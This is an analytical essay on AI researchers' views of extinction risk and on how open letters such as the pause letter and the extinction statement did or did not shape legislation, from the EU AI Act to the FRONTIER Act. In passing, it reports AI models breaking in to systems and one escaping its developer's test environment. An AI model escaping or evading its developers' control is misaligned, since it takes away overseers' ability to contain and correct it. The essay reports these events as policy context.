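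The same method would give a misleading result for AI. The roughly 310 AI scientists who signed the extinction statement could form the convinced group, but the obvious source for the unconvinced group is the BCS counter-letter, which published only about 55 names, few of them AI researchers. Yann LeCun, who made his objections in interviews, would be missing. Mainly because sceptics put little effort into collecting signatures, a ranking by publications might show nearly unanimous fear of extinction among leading AI scientists. The surveys show no such agreement.

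Publications are also a worse measure of expertise in AI than in climate science. A climate researcher's papers are usually about the climate, which was the subject in dispute, whereas most AI papers are about making systems work better.

### What AI researchers agree on

AI researchers' agreement is best supported on whether the risk deserves attention. Signatures alone show that hundreds of them think it does, if they meant what they signed. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that the field should be concerned, which suggests that most researchers think so. The true share would be below half only if those who agreed were more than three times as likely to reply as those who didn't. About 70% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. But deserving attention is a low standard, and the UCL survey suggests that most researchers worry more about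 something else.

There is no agreement on the size of the risk. The signatures could not have revealed any, because the extinction statement gives no probability. The surveys contain thousands of estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, ranging from 0% to 100%. The heads of leading AI companies have mentioned figures of about 10% to 25%, above the median researcher's. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is also above the median. At least 38% of the respondents in 2023 gave 10% or more, though with no such deadline, so his view was not eccentric, but it did not represent most of the field.

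Surveys have found less agreement on policy than on the importance of the problem, but this may be changing. In 2023, about a third of AI Impacts respondents thought slower progress than in recent years would be better for humanity, while slightly more preferred faster progress. Field found little consensus, even within each profession, on when anyone should build AI that surpasses human scientists. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

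Opinion may well have changed after three years of rapid progress and a summer of break-ins by AI models, but the two results are not directly comparable. "Frontier AI" covers only the most advanced systems, so a researcher could want to slow those down while welcoming faster progress elsewhere. "Slowing or stopping" also combines people who would accept a modest delay with people who want a ban.

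Signatures are a poor guide to these differences. Some early signatories of the pause letter disliked its request, and the roughly 4% of staff at three leading companies who signed the July 2026 letter asked only for the ability to slow down later. A survey could describe a particular bill, such as the one to ban superintelligence, to a random sample of AI researchers and ask whether they would support it. Until someone does that, legislators can't know whether AI researchers want their bills.

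## What legislators did after the AI statements

Politicians have often quoted the AI statements, and governments have held hearings and summits soon after them. Few legislators have cited a statement in a bill, and there is no good evidence that any law passed by August 2026 would have been different without one. The best candidate for such a law is the European Union's AI Act, whose negotiators publicly answered the pause letter while writing rules for the most capable models, though they had proposed such rules two weeks before the letter appeared. In experiments, officials shift their views towards what experts tell them, but nobody seems to have tested whether a list of signatures has the same effect.

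### Four grades of effect

A statement can affect politics in four ways, from weakest to strongest: a politician quotes it, officials hold a hearing or summit because of it, legislators cite it in a bill or resolution as a reason to act, or a law changes because of it. This ranking measures how closely politicians tied themselves to a statement, not how much they achieved, so a summit of 28 governments may matter more than a citation in a bill that never leaves committee.

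Quotations and citations are easy to check, because the words are in the speech or the bill. It is much harder to show that a hearing or a law happened because of a statement, since that requires a judgement about what politicians would have done without it. The order of events settles very little. Suppose that a legislature holds hearings on AI at random times, averaging one every two months. The chance of at least one hearing in the three months after a letter is then

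1 − e^(−3/2) ≈ 78%

even if no legislator has read the letter.

The timing is weaker evidence that the statements influenced legislators because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both come out in the months before the pause letter. Local Republican officials in the United States moved towards majority support for regulating AI between the spring of 2022 and the early summer of 2023. ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came out in that period, so nobody can tell from the change which of them contributed to it.

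Dates are more useful for ruling out a letter's influence than for showing it, because a letter can't prompt a proposal that already exists. If legislators copied a statement's wording or dropped an earlier plan after reading it, that suggests the statement influenced them.

### California endorses the same principles twice

In 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release, California's legislature became the first to endorse a signed AI statement, the Asilomar AI Principles. Researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers had agreed on the 23 principles at a meeting at Asilomar in January 2017. One is that people should plan for "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact. Another is that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists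 Demis Hassabis, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk among more than 3,800 signatories.

In ACR 215, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the California Legislature expressed support for the principles as guiding values for AI policy. No member voted against the resolution. It is a clear case of legislators formally citing a signed statement, but resolutions of this kind are not binding.

In June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, Assemblyman Josh Hoover introduced a resolution called ACR 96. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023), an analysis by committee staff, quoted the extinction sentence in full. The staff also noted that the measure was "virtually identical" to the 2018 resolution, so the statement can't have influenced its content, although it may have encouraged Hoover to bring the resolution back. They added that ACR 96 did not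 specifically address the existential threat, even though the principles it endorsed mention existential risks by name.

The Assembly adopted ACR 96 by 74 votes to 0 that August. It was referred to a Senate committee nine days later, the last step recorded in Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023). Bills that would have cost money or imposed duties did worse that year. The appropriations committees had shelved two that the staff listed, one to create a state office for AI and another to regulate automated decision tools. No company or campaign group registered support for or opposition to ACR 96, presumably because none expected it to change anything.

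### The European Parliament answers the pause letter

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated AI mainly by use, with strict rules for uses such as hiring or policing. A model like GPT-4 has thousands of uses, so legislators had to decide whether to regulate the model itself.

Twelve members of the European Parliament wrote *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), which Agence Europe dates to 17 April. They included the two members in charge of the AI Act, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, and eight who were negotiating it for their political groups. They could carry out much of what they promised, unlike most people who sign open letters.

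The twelve wrote that they shared some of the pause letter's concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They agreed with what they called its core message, that AI needed "significant political attention", but did not endorse the pause. They promised to write rules for foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and asked the presidents of the Commission and the United States to convene a global summit.

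The European Parliament kept the promise about rules by giving providers of foundation models a series of duties in its draft of the AI Act. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called these duties perhaps the most significant change from earlier drafts. The Parliament then had to agree on a single text with the national governments, which the Council of the EU represents. A Council note (2023) sets out a compromise that uses numerical thresholds to identify models with "systemic risks". The final Act requires the companies behind such models to assess and reduce those risks, and its preamble mentions the difficulty of keeping models in line with human intentions.

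The plan to cover general-purpose AI in European law was older than the pause letter. The Council had included general-purpose AI in its own version in late 2022. Fortune (2023) reported that the members leading the Parliament's work presented their ideas on general-purpose AI on 14 March 2023, two weeks before the letter became public.

The twelve also gave a different reason for acting: the arrival of powerful AI that anyone could use. Agence Europe similarly reported that a committee vote due on 26 April was postponed because of new systems such as ChatGPT. *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* (Hendrix, 2023) covered a separate appeal, four days before the members' letter, in which other experts asked for the same rules. Timnit Gebru, who had rejected the pause letter, helped write the appeal, so experts on both sides of that dispute wanted general-purpose models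 in the Act.

The pause letter probably strengthened a plan that the negotiators already had. It may have helped more in the autumn, when France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties with self-regulation and the French AI company Mistral lobbied against the duties. Legislators find it harder to drop a rule quietly when the public is worried. But many things had worried the public by then, and nobody has shown that the duties survived because of the letter.

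### Von der Leyen quotes the extinction statement

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the extinction sentence to the Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* that September. She accurately attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts", although more than half of the signatories were not AI scientists.

Her next proposals had little to do with extinction. She said the Commission's "number one priority" was for AI to develop in a human-centric, transparent and responsible way, and asked legislators to adopt the AI Act soon. The Commission had proposed the Act two years before the statement. She also wanted a global panel of experts on AI, modelled on the United Nations climate panel. Canada and France had proposed a similar panel in 2018, and the UN set one up in 2025. The new initiative she announced that day would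 let AI start-ups train their models on Europe's public supercomputers.

Fearing superintelligence is consistent with helping small companies train small models. Still, apart from the quotation, it is hard to find anything in her speech that depended on the statement.

### Sunak and the Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded faster, saying the day after the statement came out that his government was looking at it very carefully. A week later Britain announced it would host the first global summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak quoted the statement and added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk.

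On 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park, as did the European Union. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but didn't mention extinction. Britain also founded an AI Safety Institute to test models. Axios reported that Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had told a conference beforehand that one summit could never change the world but could create an "institutional framework". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute was "pretty hopeful" that the British process was the best available way to slow AI down, but none of the governments at Bletchley agreed to slow it.

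The summit is the most plausible case of a statement leading to an official event, because its announcement came soon after the statement and concerned the same danger. But Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before they publicly signed the statement, and the official account of the meeting mentions existential threats. In April his government had promised £100 million for a taskforce on large models, and the twelve European legislators had asked for a summit. Sunak also wanted Britain to be seen as a leader in AI. The statement may have helped persuade him to devote the summit to the most advanced models, but the three executives could have done that in person.

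### The Senate hearings of 2023

In September 2023 the Future of Life Institute listed congressional hearings, emergency White House meetings and a stronger European draft law among the developments since its letter. It did not say the letter had caused them, but it credited the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk.

The best-known hearing was on 16 May, seven weeks after the pause letter and two weeks before the extinction statement. Sam Altman, Gary Marcus and an IBM executive testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. The senators discussed the proposed pause, and Altman repeated that OpenAI was not about to start training GPT-5. The senators were thinking about ChatGPT as well as the letter. Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing an AI imitation of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written.

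Extinction was apparently not his main concern. He read out Altman's 2015 statement about superhuman AI threatening humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

On 25 July the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had all signed the extinction statement by then. As a company head and two of the world's most cited AI researchers, they were obvious people to invite, though signing may have helped bring them to the senators' attention. Blumenthal and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley later proposed a licensing system for advanced AI, which Congress did not enact. Marcus complained in the institute's September release that "no new laws have passed".

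### State laws in California and New York

In 2024, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have made developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio supported it, while Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng opposed it. The four had divided the same way over the statement. Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

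Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Wiener used the group's report to draft a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which has similar aims, that December.

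California's legislators mention the academics' report in the findings at the start of SB 53. Staff quoted the extinction statement in their analysis of ACR 96. Even if they had also quoted it in their analyses of these bills, that would show only that members had been given the statement. Staff analyses are background and not part of the law.

An indirect effect is more plausible. The extinction statement made the Center for AI Safety well known, which may have helped it get SB 1047 written. The fight over SB 1047 led to the academics' report, which led to SB 53. But every step had other causes, including Wiener's interest in the subject. The Center's staff and money may also have mattered more than the signatures it collected.

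### Lawmakers sign a statement about a statement

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, has used the extinction statement more systematically than anyone else. As of August 2026, its *Superintelligent AI* claimed the support of over 125 British lawmakers, including a former minister for AI, and more than 30 Canadian ones. The British lawmakers signed a text that opens by citing what Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads had said about extinction.

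The group's website opens with the claim that top experts say AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The 2023 signatories compared AI extinction risk and nuclear war only as priorities, so a legislator who relies on the website would think the experts had endorsed a stronger claim than they did.

The supporters make up about 8% of the roughly 1,500 members of the two Houses of Parliament. ControlAI reports that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024, and says its British supporters joined partly because they had received thousands of messages from the public. It is hard to say what persuaded them, and members who had read the experts' one-sentence statement, attended a briefing and heard from constituents might not know themselves which mattered most.

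The lawmakers asked the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. The Labour Party had made that promise in its June 2024 manifesto, before the briefings began. As of August 2026, Britain does not seem to have passed such a law.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House on 23 July 2026. The employees of AI companies published their letter five days later, so it can't have prompted the bill. The bill grew out of a draft called the Great American AI Act, which the two members had released on 4 June, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

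The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make large developers publish safety plans, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It lists ways a model might do this, such as helping to make a weapon or evading its developer's control. Much of this wording matches the definition in California's SB 53, which is good evidence that the drafters borrowed from it. They did not borrow from any of the open letters in the same way. The bill also has no findings, the section in which sponsors often explain why Congress should act.

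The sponsors gave their reasons in a press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and none of them cited an open letter. Scott Peters thanked researchers, experts and civil society advocates for improving the draft, so experts influenced the bill by commenting on its provisions. Erin Houchin pointed to the AI system that had escaped from its developer's test environment "just this week". Several sponsors wanted one national standard instead of different rules in every state. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also lists uniformity and preemption, meaning federal rules that override state ones, among the reasons the two lead sponsors gave for the June draft. AI companies have lobbied for preemption for years.

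The escape can't have prompted the bill either, because the June draft came first. The text of the bill is dated 22 July, which left little time to write new provisions in response. The incident could still have helped the sponsors win support. In September the bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The table gives each response the highest grade the evidence supports. It includes Senator Bernie Sanders's data centre bill of March 2026, which quotes two of the letters in its findings.

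| Response | Statement | Highest grade shown | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's ACR 215, 2018 | Asilomar principles | Cited in a resolution | Campaigning by the organisers |
| European legislators' letter, 2023 | Pause letter | Quoted | ChatGPT |
| AI Act's rules for models | Pause letter | None, though some effect is likely | Earlier drafts, ChatGPT, other experts |
| Von der Leyen's speech, 2023 | Extinction statement | Quoted | Her existing AI policy |
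| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Extinction statement | Quoted, and perhaps a summit | Sunak's meeting with company heads |
| Senate hearing, May 2023 | Pause letter | Discussed, and perhaps a hearing | ChatGPT |
| SB 53, 2025 | Extinction statement | None | The academics' report |
| British lawmakers' support for ControlAI | Extinction statement | Quoted | Briefings, messages from the public |
| Sanders's data centre bill, 2026 | Pause letter, 2025 superintelligence statement | Cited in a bill | Concern about jobs and electricity |
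| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Employees' letter | None | State laws, industry lobbying |

### Eleven years of talks on autonomous weapons

Three years may be too short to judge a statement. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers, including Hassabis, Russell and LeCun, signed its call for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without meaningful human control.

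The letter had several advantages over those of 2023. The researchers made one specific demand and knew a lot about whether such weapons were feasible. People who later disagreed about extinction risk all signed it. Few of the signers' employers made weapons, so a ban would have cost those companies little.

On 21 November 2026, more than eleven years later, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write them, and the governments have not decided whether they will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

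A coalition of campaign groups demanded a ban in April 2013, and governments agreed that November to discuss the subject, so the researchers' later letter did not start the talks. The letter's most plausible effect came in December 2016, when governments set up a formal group of experts. But the group worked by consensus, so any one country could block a decision, and for years some did. Meanwhile, diplomats saw what armed drones could do in the war in Ukraine, and the war made armies keener to have them.

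A long delay makes a letter's influence harder to judge. The autonomous weapons letter would have looked like a failure in 2019. A campaigner in 2026 could call it a success, though many other things had happened in the eleven years since the letter. The test ban of 1963 raised the same problem after only eight years. The delay also made success on autonomous weapons less valuable, because armies developed the technology while diplomats discussed it.

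### What happens when researchers tell officials what experts think

We can't tell from the historical record what legislators would have done without a statement. Researchers can test the effect of expert views with an experiment in which they choose at random who hears from the experts. The most relevant one is in *Do Policymakers Listen To Experts?* (2021), by the political scientist Nathan Lee. He surveyed 690 state and local policymakers in the United States, about equally divided between Republicans and Democrats, on needle exchanges for drug users, genetically modified (GM) food and rent control.

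Some respondents, chosen at random, read one extra sentence saying that experts from several universities had studied an issue and concluded that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, that GM food is safe to eat, or that rent control does not make affordable housing more available overall. All respondents then guessed what share of the relevant experts believed this and said how much they supported the policy. Lee converted the answers to scales from 0 to 1.

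| Issue | Increase in estimated expert agreement | Shift towards the policy the finding favours |
|---|---|---|
| Needle exchanges | 0.10 | 0.04 (could be chance) |
| GM food | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Rent control | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Respondents estimated agreement in bands of 20 percentage points, each worth 0.25 on the scale, so an increase of 0.14 is about 11 percentage points. Policy support had seven levels, and a shift of 0.09 is about half of one level. For example, the average among officials who slightly supported rent control would move by about this much if half of them became neutral and the rest didn't change.

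Lee then showed the sentence to the officials who had not seen it and asked them again. Their answers moved 0.03 to 0.06 towards the experts on the three issues, and those initially opposed moved at least roughly as much as those initially neutral. This is encouraging, though people who answer the same question twice within minutes may guess what the researcher hopes to find.

Lee concludes in his summary that policymakers update towards the evidence whether or not it suits their side, but one result in his appendix is less reassuring. When he simply counted how many officials agreed with the experts, the sentence about rent control raised the share of Republicans opposed to rent control by about 21 percentage points, and the share of Democrats by only 5. Republicans were already more sceptical of rent control, so party loyalty probably affected who was persuaded. The other two issues showed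 no clear difference of this kind.

Hicks, Bondi and colleagues found the study "nearly perfectly replicable" in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*. This makes errors in the analysis unlikely, but does not show that other officials would react the same way. Lee's respondents came from places that were more urban than is typical and had voted less for Donald Trump. They also answered right after reading the sentence, with no lobbyist to contradict it and no vote to cast. A more recent experiment with local officials, described in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, also found that strong evidence can change their attitudes.

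### A test with emails about AI

Only one of these experiments was about AI. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some legislators received expert information with a fact sheet. Others received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. A control group received only background about the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who signed up for or attended a webinar on AI.

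The full study, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, found that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases. If 5% of the control group had responded, for example, the rate would have been 6.4% with expert information and 6.7% with a story. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. They also found that legislators were as interested in AI's ethical effects as in its economic ones, and that those in states without AI laws responded more.

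Clicking on a link shows attention, not agreement or a willingness to vote a certain way. Still, the result fits how politicians have talked about AI since. Houchin cited an escaped model rather than any of several expert statements. Joe Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press in 2023 that the president had become more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI.

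### One sentence about experts and a list of names

Lee told officials that experts "from several universities" had reached a conclusion, without saying that most experts agreed. The officials then raised their estimates of how many experts believed it. Officials evidently treat the word of some experts as evidence of what the rest believe, and they could draw the same inference from a list of signatures.

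In Lee's experiment the inference was reasonable because he chose findings that were well established in their fields. But a legislator who reads that hundreds of AI scientists signed a statement on extinction may conclude that most of the field expects extinction, which the surveys contradict. If signatures influence officials the way Lee's sentence did, they would be about as persuasive for a minority view as for a majority one.

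Signatures may also have a weaker effect. Lee's experts had studied what a policy does, while people who warn of extinction are forecasting something that has never happened. Lee's officials knew which policy the finding supported, but the extinction statement named no policy, so von der Leyen could use it to argue for the AI Act, Sunak for a summit, and ControlAI's supporters for binding regulation. Officials can also see who signed, and may discount the heads of AI companies or hear about a counter-letter. But a famous signatory such as Hinton may carry more weight than an unnamed professor.

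Officials may want a different kind of evidence. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) reports a November 2025 experiment in which 1,713 local policymakers weighed different features of evidence before recommending whether to expand a policy. The researchers also varied how they presented the policy's effects and costs. Open letters on AI have given legislators almost no evidence about the effects and costs of policies.

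The effect of signatures would not be hard to measure. Researchers could describe the same AI bill to three random groups of state legislators. One group would also see a list of signatories, another would see the results of a survey of AI researchers, and the third would see neither. Lee detected a shift of 0.08 with about 230 officials in each group. Three groups of that size would total about 690 legislators, roughly one in eleven of those in office.
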